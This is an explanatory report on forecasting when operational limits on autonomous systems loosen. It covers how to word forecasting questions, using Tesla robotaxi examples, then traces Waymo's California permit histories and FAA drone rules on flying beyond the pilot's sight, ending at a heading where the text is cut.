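# Forecasting how fast operational restrictions on autonomous systems get relaxed

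## What counts as relaxing a restriction, and how to write a question about it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones, trading algorithms and AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act, for instance by running code, sending messages or buying things. Almost all autonomous systems work under limits on where they may go, what they may do and how closely a person must watch them. Some limits loosen within months of a system's first use, others stay for years, and a few come back after an accident.

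Insurers, city transport offices, investors and companies deciding how much work to hand to software have reason to want a date, or at least a probability, for the next loosening of restrictions. They first have to agree on what would count, which can be difficult. In 2025, traders staked millions of dollars on whether Tesla would launch a driverless taxi service, and they ended up arguing at length over the meaning of "launch" and "driverless".

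An operational restriction is a limit on where, when, how or under whose supervision an autonomous system may act. The granting authority is whoever can give or withdraw permission, such as a regulator, legislature, exchange, developer, employer or ordinary user. A relaxation is a dated decision that lets the system do something that was off limits before, and a re-tightening is a dated decision that takes a permission back. Both definitions require a dated decision because a forecaster needs a specific event to predict, so a regulator's growing comfort with drones does not count on its own.

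| Field | Restriction | Granting authority | Relaxation | Re-tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | A person must sit in the driver's seat during tests | State motor vehicle department | The department issues a permit for tests with the seat empty | The department suspends the permit after a crash |
| Drones | The pilot must keep the aircraft in sight | National aviation regulator | The regulator grants one operator a waiver (permission to depart from a general rule under stated conditions) | The regulator cancels the waiver |
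| Trading | An algorithm may send only so many orders a second | The exchange | The exchange raises the cap | The exchange lowers it after a disorderly day |
| AI agents | A coding agent must ask before it runs each command | The user or the employer | The user switches on automatic approval | The employer disables that setting for all staff |

### Four kinds of restriction

Limits on place and conditions set where and when a system may work. For a driving system, engineers call the permitted places, roads, speeds, hours and weather its operational design domain. Requirements for human supervision set who must watch the system, from where, and how fast they must be able to step in. Limits on actions and amounts set what the system may do and how much, such as whether it may carry the public, place an order above a certain value or spend a customer's money. Limits on the number of units cap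 how many cars, aircraft or running copies an operator may have at once.

One kind of restriction can loosen while another stays the same or tightens, so a question about loosening needs to name the restriction. Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, on June 22, 2025 under limits of all four kinds. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week*, described nearly a dozen cars working downtown for invited riders only, with a Tesla employee in each passenger seat as a safety monitor. Early that September, Tesla opened its app to the general public, according to news reports gathered in OECD's *Tesla Opens Robotaxi App to Public Amid Safety and Regulatory Concerns* (2025). In the same week, users of Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, were sharing reports that Tesla had moved the monitor into the driver's seat.

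### Three dates, and the length of a wait

A permission, the first operation under it, and routine use each have their own date, and the date of routine use is usually the vaguest. In Austin, the three dates spanned more than a year. Texas law already let Tesla run cars with nobody in the driver's seat when the service opened, according to a trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025), but Tesla kept safety monitors in the cars. The first passenger rides without a monitor came on January 22, 2026, in only "a few" of the cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Seven months later, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the fleet as a whole seemed to be running without monitors, though the "might"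 in the title shows how uncertain the date of routine use is.

Tesla was therefore the granting authority for the monitors between June and January, and a forecaster who spent those months studying the Texas legislature would have been following the wrong institution. This did not hold for long. The same trader noted that Tesla would need a license from the state's motor vehicle department by May 28, 2026 to keep operating.

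A spell is the time from a defined start, such as the filing of an application, to the decision. Spells that are still running when the data are collected are called censored, and only their minimum length is known.

Leaving out unfinished, or censored, waits makes authorities look quicker than they are. Suppose five companies apply for the same permit. Three get it after 6, 10 and 14 months, and the other two are still waiting after 20 and 24. The finished waits average 10 months, but the median for all five is 14 months and the average will be at least 14.8. Methods based on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a wait ends given that it has not ended yet, use both finished and censored waits.

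A question about how long a restriction takes to be relaxed needs to define the start of that period as carefully as the end. For more than a year, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been saying that driverless service in California was months away, pending regulators' approval. Yet in February 2026 Tesla held only the state's entry-level permit, which requires a person in the driver's seat, and a spokesperson for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the company had not applied for anything more, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*. An applicant for a driverless testing permit must first log 50,000 test miles. Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) reports that Tesla logged none in 2025, for the sixth consecutive year.

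Tesla's California spell had not begun if it is counted from the filing of an application. If it is counted from July 2025, when Tesla started selling rides in the San Francisco Bay Area with human drivers, it had lasted sixteen months by the end of November 2026 and was still open. Either start is defensible, but it is not defensible to mix the two in one dataset or to start the clock at a chief executive's remark.

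### Rules for a question with one answer

The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, include a test that they credit to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitely whether the event happened. "Will Tesla go driverless?" fails because even a clairvoyant who had watched every ride would need a definition of "driverless" to answer.

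A question about a permission has a good chance of passing if it names the authority, the act, the threshold, when the time period starts and the source that will settle the answer.

A question should name both the authority and its specific action, since one activity may need several approvals. For a driverless taxi in California, the Los Angeles Times (2025) listed a carrier permit known as a TCP, admission to the autonomous vehicle program of the state's Public Utilities Commission, and further permits from the DMV. Tesla's Bay Area service, with a driver in every car, runs under a TCP. The question "Has California approved Tesla's taxis?" could therefore already be answered Yes, even though a driverless service needs more than a TCP.

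A question's threshold can be ambiguous whether it is written as a number or in ordinary words. In December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised miles. A question with a threshold of "ten million driverless miles" could not have been resolved from that figure. The wording was the problem in a 2016 bet, described by Rethink Priorities, about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the parties needed an arbiter. Early in 2026 the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket disagreed over whether the rapper Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket ruled that it was, and Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to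 Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

Metaculus asks question writers to put explicit dates in the text and to give a time zone. A deadline such as "within two years" also needs a start date.

The best sources are ones that an authority publishes on a schedule. For example, the California DMV reports every year how many test miles permit holders drive, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives more than 9 million for the latest period. The question writer still has to check the dates such a source uses. The DMV's year runs from December 1 to November 30 and the figures came out on February 20, so a question about "miles in 2025" that closes on December 31 matches neither the reporting period nor the publication date. Metaculus also asks for a fallback in case the source disappears.

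A company's own label is poor evidence that a restriction has been relaxed. Tesla (2025) told investors that it had launched a Bay Area service "using Robotaxi technology". Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) calls Robotaxi "live in seven major metros", including the Bay Area, but a later table lists the Bay Area's status as "Safety Driver". Metaculus's checklist for approving questions warns against making an outcome depend on somebody saying particular words. But one condition of the Polymarket question *Tesla launches unsupervised full self driving (FSD) by...?* is that Tesla or Musk must call the feature "Full Self-Driving" or something equivalent.

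People disagree about how strictly a question should specify its data source. The creator of Manifold's *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* (2025) required 10,000 rides but named no source for the count, planning to make an informed guess at year's end. One participant declined to bet without knowing in advance which data source, however flawed, would decide the question. The creator replied that with a fixed source, the question would resolve No if Tesla published nothing, even if everyone agreed it had succeeded. The creator is right about this bias, but the participant has the better case when other people must rely on the forecast, because forecasters can read a fixed rule and allow for its bias. Naming a fallback source would remove some of that bias.

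Partial permissions and reversals also need a rule, and at least three are possible. A question can resolve yes if something happens at any time before a deadline, even if it is later reversed. It can depend on the situation on a given day, as in Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate* (2025), which counted only service "as of 31 December 2025". Or it can require the permission to last. Manifold's 10,000-ride question mixed these rules. Rides counted cumulatively and gaps of months were allowed, but the service had to be running on the last day of the year. Its creator settled most of this late, in a series of clarifications that ended five days after the Austin launch.

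### Has Tesla gone driverless?

By November 2026, Tesla's taxis ran without a supervisor in Texas and Florida and with one in the Bay Area. Forecasters had worded their questions differently, so the questions had almost every possible answer.

On Polymarket, a share pays a dollar if an event happens, so its price in cents can be read as a percentage chance. The terms of its question on whether Tesla would launch a driverless robotaxi service by June 30, 2025, preserved in Accrue's *Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?*, allowed a human on board as long as nobody was positioned to take control. Tesla's passenger-seat monitors therefore did not rule out a Yes, but its service was open only to invited riders, and invite-only programs did not qualify. Hours before the deadline, with $7.2 million staked, Hetzner found that the price had fallen to 2%. Polymarket then ran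 the same wording with a deadline of October 31. Tesla opened the app to the public in September, and the last trades shown for that question on Struct, a site that tracks the market, are at 99.9 cents for Yes. Opening bookings to the public decided the question, without any need for the cars to drive better.

Questions also differ in whether they allow a human supervisor in the car. Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required that the public ride without a safety driver by the end of June, and it resolved No on July 3. Manifold's 10,000-ride question ruled out any observer in the car. It resolved No on January 19, 2026, three days before the first rides without one. In a question on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, a safety driver was "immaterial" but riders had to pay, so the Bay Area could count. That question closed at "2 or 3" metropolitan areas,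 which the crowd had given a 57% chance.

The wording of a question even determined whether the launch raised or lowered its odds. The odds on a separate Polymarket contract, for unsupervised driving within the year, had been fairly high until the taxis appeared in late June with a monitor on board. By Tesla's next earnings report, the odds were at their lowest since the contract opened in May, according to Sherwood News.

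The answers below apply five plain wordings to the same facts.

| Wording | End of June 2025 | End of 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla sells rides in cars running its driving software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any member of the public can book a car with nobody positioned to take control | No, invitation only | Yes, to judge by Polymarket prices | Yes, in Texas and Florida |
| Some paying passengers ride with no Tesla employee in the car | No | No | Yes, since January |
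| The Austin fleet as a whole runs that way | No | No | Apparently, since August |
| Tesla runs that way everywhere it sells rides | No | No | No, because of the Bay Area |

Manifold's question about summer 2025 depended on whether Tesla's cars were at level 4, meaning that the system does all the driving within its domain and never needs a person to take over. Its creator wrote fourteen answers to anticipated objections. One sticking point was what the monitor's stop button did. If it braked hard to prevent a crash, that would imply supervision, and so something less than level 4, but a button that made the car pull over when it safely could would not. Tesla had not published enough for outsiders to tell which it was. In April 2026, nearly eight months after the deadline, the question was still open, at 11%. Level 4 may well be what people most want to know about, but it depends on how a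 system works internally. A permission is easier to forecast on because somebody has to issue it.

New hardware caused the other problem. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put its Cybercab into service in Austin, a car with no steering wheel, brake pedal or other means for passengers to take control (Fortune, 2026). Polymarket's 2025 terms gave "no safety driver in the driver's seat" as their example of a qualifying ride, but a Cybercab has no driver's seat. Any sensible judge would still count the ride, but a question meant to stay open for several years should describe what a person can do, not where the person sits.

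### Trusting AI agents with money

"Will AI agents be trusted with money by 2028?" has most of these faults. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Trusted" leaves out who does the trusting. A user, a developer, an employer, a bank and a court might each extend trust on different dates. "Money" could mean a grocery order or a pension fund. For broad themes, Metaculus recommends a set of narrow questions instead of one wide one. The first question in such a set might read as follows.

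> Between January 1 and December 31, 2027 (UTC), will OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Amazon offer US consumers an AI agent whose default settings let it complete a single purchase of $500 or more from an outside seller without a person approving that purchase?

The authority is the developer, since it chooses the default setting. A user who loosens that setting is a different authority and belongs in a different question. The act is a completed payment. Tapping a confirmation or entering a code from the bank counts as approving a purchase, but connecting a card or telling the agent to find and book a flight does not. Any adult subscriber in at least 25 states must be able to use the agent without an invitation. Business accounts and purchases from the developer's own store do not count.

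The answer is determined by the developer's published terms and help pages, as saved by a public web archive. If those pages don't address the question, the answer is based on test purchases reported by two national news organizations. If there are no such reports, the answer is No.

On the day the question opens, the writer should check that no listed product already meets the terms, and raise the sum if one does. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" as a common failure, and an event that has already happened is a clear example.

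To account for reversals, the permission must stay in force for 30 consecutive days within 2027. If the developer withdraws it after that, the answer is still Yes. A companion question covers whether any such permission is in force on December 31.

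## The first history: robotaxi permits in California

California is a good place to start because one of its two regulators publishes the filing and decision dates of every application to run a paid driverless taxi service. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has gone through the process four times, waiting between 42 and 241 days for a decision. The waits did not get steadily shorter as the company gained experience, and the most recent was the second longest.

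### Two agencies

The DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and which roads. A manufacturer specifies the operational design domain in its application and may not go beyond it without a new approval. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses charter carriers, decides whether the company may carry passengers in those cars and charge fares. The CPUC leaves it to the DMV to judge whether the car drives safely. It reviews a passenger safety plan explaining how the company will help riders find the right car, respond to them during a ride, deal with hostile people and serve passengers with disabilities.

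CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes four permits. A "pilot" permit covers free rides only, and a "deployment" permit allows fares. Each type has one version for vehicles with a safety driver and another for vehicles without one. A company needs the corresponding DMV permit first.

| What Waymo could do | Agency | Date of permission |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a safety driver | DMV | September 2014, as part of Google |
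| Test with nobody in the driver's seat | DMV | October 30, 2018 |
| Carry passengers free, with a safety driver | CPUC | July 2019 |
| Charge fares, with a safety driver | CPUC | February 28, 2022 |
| Carry passengers free, with no driver | CPUC | November 18, 2022 |
| Charge fares, with no driver | CPUC | August 10, 2023 |

Nearly five years passed between Waymo's permit to test empty cars and its permit to charge for rides in them. Waymo could not have applied for the permit to charge during the first two of those years, because the CPUC did not create its deployment programs until November 2020. The DMV had only begun taking applications for tests without a driver on April 2, 2018, seven months before it approved Waymo's, according to *Waymo fully driverless car permit california dmv* (2018). Measuring from a company's first tests therefore includes time regulators spend writing rules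 as well as time they spend applying them.

Two companies can also reach the same stage on very different terms. CPUC (2022) announced the first permits for paid rides with a safety driver, one for Waymo and one for Cruise, which General Motors owned. Waymo could operate at any hour on roads of up to 65 miles per hour. Cruise could operate only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour, according to Mondaq's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits*.

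### The DMV's rules of 2026

The California DMV adopted a major revision of its rules on April 28, 2026. According to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company testing ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 more without one, before it can apply for commercial use. Heavy trucks, which the old rules excluded, need ten times as many miles at each step.

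Companies must also submit a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended domain. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover functional safety (what the car does when a part fails), the safety of the intended function (whether the design is safe when nothing has failed), AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), each safety case must address 14 topics. Federal regulators have only encouraged companies to submit safety assessments voluntarily, and most of what they received was high-level description.

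The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single engineering standard covers these systems, so the DMV requires each company to state which methods it used and how its evidence supports its conclusions. DMV staff, who may bring in outside experts to judge the result, must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. Covington points out that the rules do not define that phrase.

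Seven kinds of change need a fresh DMV approval:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new area
- the removal of a listed restriction, such as one on fog
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

Each requires the company to update its safety case and, for an ordinary car, to drive at least 25,000 test miles. The list does not include adding more cars of an approved model.

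The rules give the DMV 30 business days to tell a company that its application is incomplete, and another 30 after it is complete to ask for corrections. They set no number of days for the final decision, but refer to time limits in the state's vehicle code. An application that the DMV has sent back expires a year after the company first submitted it, so it can lapse without a decision.

The DMV can now also cut a company's fleet, area or hours, or make it put a person back in the car, without suspending the whole permit. It must lift the restriction once the company shows it has fixed the problem. The DMV may well tighten and relax restrictions more often as a result, mostly in small ways, in which case a base rate from earlier years would be too low.

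Waymo received all three of its area approvals under the old rules, so they cannot show how much time a safety case adds. The CPUC's requirements did not change.

### Waymo's four filings

| Territory | DMV approves the area | Waymo files with the CPUC | CPUC approves | Wait | Protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Before the filing | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 days | 1 |
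| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 days | 5 |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 days | 0 |
| 18 counties, from Sonoma to San Diego | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 days | 2 |

Each filing was an advice letter, under a procedure the CPUC modeled on its rules for utilities. A company's first request to run a paid driverless service goes to the commissioners, who vote on it in public. If the company later wants to change its operations in a way that affects its safety plan, it files a simpler letter that staff can approve.

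The vote explains much of the first wait. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) shows that staff extended the protest period twice, the second time at San Francisco's request, so it closed 49 days after the filing. Staff then took 101 days to publish a draft decision. The commissioners voted 91 days after that, and the law required at least 30 of those days for public review.

Staff decisions have their own timetable. If staff have not approved a letter within 30 days, they suspend it for up to 120 days, and they can then extend the suspension by up to 180 more, for a maximum of 330 days. The word "suspended" caused some alarm in February 2024, when Insurance Journal's *California Puts Waymo Robotaxi Expansion Application on Hold Until June 19* (2024) connected the hold with rising safety concerns. Waymo correctly called it a routine step. Staff approved the letter nine days after reporters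 noticed the suspension, and 110 days before the June deadline. CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* states that the deadline is only a maximum.

The DMV's approvals are harder to use because the CPUC's letters give the dates of the approvals but not of the applications, so the letters don't show how long each approval took. The approvals can still mark the start of a different period, from permission to drive in an area to permission to charge passengers there. For Waymo, the three periods lasted 50, 63 and 266 days. The third was longer partly because Waymo filed with the CPUC 68 days after the DMV's approval, having filed within nine days of each of the first two.

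### Why the protests failed

Anyone may protest an advice letter within 20 days, but only on certain grounds. Protesters can argue that the company gave improper notice, that the request would break a law or an earlier order, that the letter contains material errors, or that the matter is already before the commission or needs a formal hearing. They can also argue that the request is unjust or unreasonable, unless that would reopen something the commission has already decided. Policy objections are not valid grounds when the request follows existing rules.

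In the first round, San Francisco agencies asked the CPUC to keep driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in set steps. They had records of driverless cars blocking traffic, though most of the cars were not Waymo's. CPUC staff ruled that the request was not a proper protest and treated it as a comment. The commissioners discussed the arguments anyway, rejected them, and put no limit on hours, area or fleet size. Their 2020 decision creating the program did not require services to grow in a set order or companies to reach a set level of past performance, and the DMV had already approved operation throughout the city at all hours.

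After that vote, the staff's review narrowed further, to whether the updated passenger safety plan met the commission's existing orders. Five protests arrived in 2024, from two local governments, two transport agencies and a group of taxi workers, and CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) rejects them all. Los Angeles's transport department wanted more local control and better data. South San Francisco took no position on the expansion and objected only to the procedure. The taxi workers came closest to a permitted ground when they argued that the plan had a material omission because it did not deal adequately with emergency crews and the general public. Staff treated this too as a complaint about the rules for such plans. They refused to hold hearings because nobody had identified a disputed fact that a hearing could settle.

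Some of the protesters then asked the commissioners to review the staff decision. The commissioners upheld it on June 20, 2024. The approval stayed in force during the review, so the appeal did not delay Waymo. In 2025 nobody protested, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025), and San José's mayor was among the supporters.

The cities' complaint has some merit. Staff kept telling them to raise policy issues in the commission's rulemaking, a separate and slower proceeding, while approvals went ahead under the old policy. In their request for a rehearing, SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, and its partners argued that the advice letter process was inadequate for a decision of this size. The CPUC answered that any new rules would also bind companies that already had permits. The number of protests has been a poor guide to timing, since the filing with five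 protests took 42 days and the one with none took 54.

### What lengthened the fourth wait

The fourth request was much bigger than the two before it. It covered two new markets, Sacramento and San Diego, and the rest of the Bay Area and Los Angeles. It also added a new vehicle, the Ojai. San Diego's transit agency and its taxi advisory committee protested. The agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, citing what happened during San Francisco's power outage in December 2025. Staff again found no proper grounds for the protests.

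But CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff made their own request on May 1, 2026, asking Waymo for more information about how it kept unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it protected riders during major service disruptions. The transit agency's protest failed, but it had raised a concern close to the second topic. Nothing in the letter shows that the protest prompted the request.

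Waymo replied on May 15 with a supplement describing age checks on accounts, detection of minors inside the car, and its incident response teams. Staff allowed ten days for new protests and received none.

This request does not explain the whole delay, because staff had already held the letter for 93 days before making it. The request, the reply and the new protest period took 27 days. Approval came 78 days later, and in that time staff extended the suspension to September 25 (Electrek, 2026). The staff letter does not explain those 78 days. The larger territory, the new vehicle and the outage are all plausible causes, but one slow case is not enough to tell which mattered. For forecasting, it is safer to conclude only that a staff review can take as long as a commissioners' vote.

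### From permission to service

Waymo gained legal permission to charge for driverless rides in San Diego and Sacramento on August 14, 2026. It said the rollout would be gradual but gave no starting date for either city. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, told Mass Transit that the timing would depend on performance rather than a set date. The same approval covered the East Bay, where he thought service was possible within months and very likely within a year.

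Such gaps between permission and use are normal. Waymo received permission to test without a driver in October 2018 but had still not begun when the CPUC admitted it to the passenger pilot in July 2019, according to Transport Topics' *California Greenlights Waymo Taxi Test Program*. In Los Angeles, Waymo took its first public riders about two weeks after it was approved in March 2024 but did not open the service to everyone until that November.

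Freeway trips took longer. Waymo did not offer them to the public until November 2025, although its August 2023 permit covered roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, which includes most urban freeways in California. Most of that 27-month delay was probably due to the company's own caution, though the permit's speed limit does not prove that Waymo was allowed on every freeway.

The growth in traffic needed no decision from the CPUC, which had declined to cap the fleet. Across all its cities, including those outside California, Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, and the number has since passed half a million. The fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to about 3,000 that December. A forecast of rides or cars therefore depends mainly on what Waymo will do, but a forecast of expansion into a new county also depends on what two agencies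 will do.

### The spells

Cruise waited for two permissions, in addition to Waymo's four. The commissioners decided both of Cruise's, although they later stayed the second after Cruise's suspension. The median wait was 237 days for the three permissions that the commissioners voted on and 54 days for the three that staff decided.

These data are limited. Two of the three votes took place on the same day, so they are hardly independent, and all the staff decisions concern one company. All six applications succeeded, so the data can't be used to estimate how often the CPUC refuses. Companies that have not applied are missing. Quartz (2026) reported that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, still needed driverless deployment permits from both agencies in July 2026, but without a filing date, Zoox can't be counted even as a censored spell.

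| Spell | Who ends it | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first paid driverless service | CPUC commissioners | November 5, 2021 | June 2, 2022 | 209 days |
| Waymo, first paid driverless service | CPUC commissioners | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 days |
| Cruise, expansion | CPUC commissioners | December 16, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 237 days |
| Waymo, Los Angeles and Peninsula | CPUC staff | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 days |
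| Waymo, San José | CPUC staff | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 days |
| Waymo, 18 counties | CPUC staff | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 days |
| Waymo, permit to test without a driver | DMV | April 2, 2018 at the earliest | October 30, 2018 | At most 211 days |
| Waymo, from that permit to the first such test | Waymo | October 30, 2018 | Not begun by July 2019 | At least 8 months (censored) |
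| Waymo, from approval to open service in Los Angeles | Waymo | March 1, 2024 | November 2024 | About 8 months |
| Waymo, from 65-mph permission to public freeway rides | Mainly Waymo | August 10, 2023 | November 2025 | About 27 months |
| Waymo, from approval to service in San Diego and Sacramento | Waymo | August 14, 2026 | No date announced at approval | Censored in August 2026 |

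## The second history: drone rules in the United States

In the United States, one national regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets most of the rules for drone flight. Every revision of those rules has kept the requirement that pilots be able to see their drones. Flight without that limit is called BVLOS, for "beyond visual line of sight". As of December 8, 2026, almost fifteen years after Congress told the FAA to accommodate drones, no general rule allowed it. But by then the FAA had approved more than a thousand individual exceptions, and companies were delivering shopping with drones that their pilots could not see. The date when drones start flying out of sight and the date when the general rule changes are therefore many years apart.

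### From exemptions to a general rule

In 2012, Congress directed the FAA for the first time to integrate drones into the national airspace, according to FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. At the time, commercial drones had to follow rules written for crewed aircraft, including some that no drone could meet. Section 333 of the 2012 law offered a way around those rules by letting the government decide that a particular drone could fly safely without the usual certification. The FAA issued the first such approval in 2014, according to its *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026).

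Companies applied one at a time, and supervision lagged behind the approvals. The Transportation Department's Inspector General (DOT OIG, 2016) found that FAA field offices lacked basic information about operators, such as where and when most drones in their areas would fly.

Part 107, which the FAA published in June 2016, made most of these exemptions unnecessary for drones under 55 pounds. Operators who keep the drone in sight, give way to every other aircraft and meet the rule's other terms need no separate permission for each job. The 2016 rule did not allow flights beyond the pilot's sight or over people without a waiver. DOT OIG describes these flights as highly valued by industry but higher in risk.

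In January 2021 the FAA published two more rules. One let operators fly over people and at night without a waiver, under certain conditions. The other required most drones to broadcast remote identification, a radio signal that gives the drone's position and helps police find its operator. Neither rule changed the sight requirement. The FAA did not design remote identification for pilots of crewed aircraft, and some beacons that meet its standard reach only a fraction of the distance a pilot would need, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

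Meanwhile, the FAA ran pilot programs that were supposed to help it write a BVLOS rule. The Integration Pilot Program paired state, local and tribal governments with drone companies from 2017 to 2020, and the FAA then launched a successor, BEYOND, according to DOT OIG. The first phase of BEYOND included 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them BVLOS, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. But the Inspector General found that the FAA was not using comprehensive data from the flights to inform its rulemaking. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports from the same audit that two participants flew 95% of the BVLOS flights.

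The start of a pilot program is therefore weak evidence that a rule is near, and it can also be hard to date. The Inspector General says BEYOND's second phase began in 2025, but AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026) reports that the FAA announced it on August 27, 2026, with room for up to eight new participants. Congress has extended the program to 2029. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) lists flights at airports and across borders among the new topics, so the FAA evidently expects to work on hard cases for years.

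### How exceptions work

An operator who wants to fly a drone out of sight can seek permission in several ways, and some operators need more than one kind of approval. A delivery company, for example, may need both an air carrier certificate and exemptions from particular rules.

| Route | Typical use | What the applicant must show | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 waiver | Inspections and police work with small drones | The flights will be safe under the waiver's terms, including how the operator will detect and avoid other aircraft | The FAA aims to decide within 90 days |
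| Exemption | Larger drones, including crop sprayers | Safety will not suffer, or will equal what the rule provides, and the public will benefit | The FAA advises filing at least 120 days ahead |
| Air carrier certificate | Package delivery for pay | The company meets the rules for small commercial carriers | An average of 2.5 years at first, later 6 to 8 months |
| Section 927 waiver, with a process published in April 2026 | Tests, emergencies and new kinds of flight | The same safety standard as for an exemption, but no public benefit | No published target |

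Section 927 waivers relax procedure. The FAA will do the same safety analysis as for an exemption and may impose the same conditions, but it can skip the public notice and comment period. It handles requests in the order they arrive, and an applicant cannot pursue an exemption and a section 927 waiver at the same time.

The table lists targets, not measured waits. The best evidence on actual speed is the fall in processing time for air carrier certificates, a figure McNabb took from the Inspector General's audit. The FAA had issued only six of these certificates to drone delivery companies, so a few slow early cases could account for much of the improvement.

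### Counting waivers

Published counts of BVLOS permissions all rise steeply, but they do not form one series.

| What the source counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BVLOS approvals of all kinds, 2020 | 1,229 | McNabb, from the Inspector General |
| BVLOS approvals of all kinds, 2023 | 26,870 | McNabb, from the Inspector General |
| BVLOS waivers issued by October 2024 | 190, to 134 operators | McNabb, from the Inspector General |
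| BVLOS waivers under Part 107 approved during 2024 | 203 | AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association |
| BVLOS waivers active in July 2025 | More than 657 | AUVSI |
| BVLOS waivers approved by December 2025 | More than 1,000 | GAO |

The Inspector General's 26,870 approvals cannot be mostly waivers, since the same audit found only 190 waivers. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* gives a count of active waivers for 2025 that was 88% higher than a year before. That implies about 350 active waivers in mid-2024, more than the Inspector General found the FAA had issued by October 2024. A forecaster who took the earlier count from the audit and the later one from AUVSI would greatly exaggerate the growth.

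Most applications for Part 107 waivers fail. *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, an article by AUVSI's president in Inside Unmanned Systems, puts the estimated approval rate for all types of waiver at 9% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. The number approved rose by 256% in 2024, to 809. If those figures are right, applications grew by about 70% while the chance of success doubled, so the FAA's greater willingness to approve waivers contributed more to the increase than rising demand did. Some refusals may have had more to do with applicants' confusion than with dangerous proposals, because GAO found in 2023 that the FAA had not clearly explained its process for advanced flights.

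A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance of refusal as well as the length of the wait for a drone waiver, unlike for a robotaxi permit in California.

### How far practice got ahead of the rule

In July 2024 the FAA let several companies fly commercial drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in the same airspace for the first time, in North Texas, using shared software to keep the drones apart. GAO auditors later visited a delivery company there whose staff watched for nearby aircraft from an operations center. In August 2026, with no general BVLOS rule in force, Amazon was expanding drone delivery to nearly 500 cities (Gunn, 2026, *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*).

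"Beyond visual line of sight" (BVLOS) often meant only that the pilot could not see the drone. Many operators still posted visual observers, people on the ground who watch the drone or the sky around it. The Inspector General examined more than 44,000 BVLOS flights in BEYOND and found that operators flew fewer than 763 of them, about 2%, without an observer. FAA data on two other FAA partnership programs, with 85,753 flights between them, showed no flights without an observer.

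The true share may be higher. One operator told the Inspector General that it had flown its BVLOS flights without observers, although the FAA's data listed them as having observers. Even so, observers cost money, and drone companies generally consider flying without them essential to making a profit. By late 2024 the FAA had relaxed the sight requirement for many operators, but only a few had gained much economically.

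### Part 108

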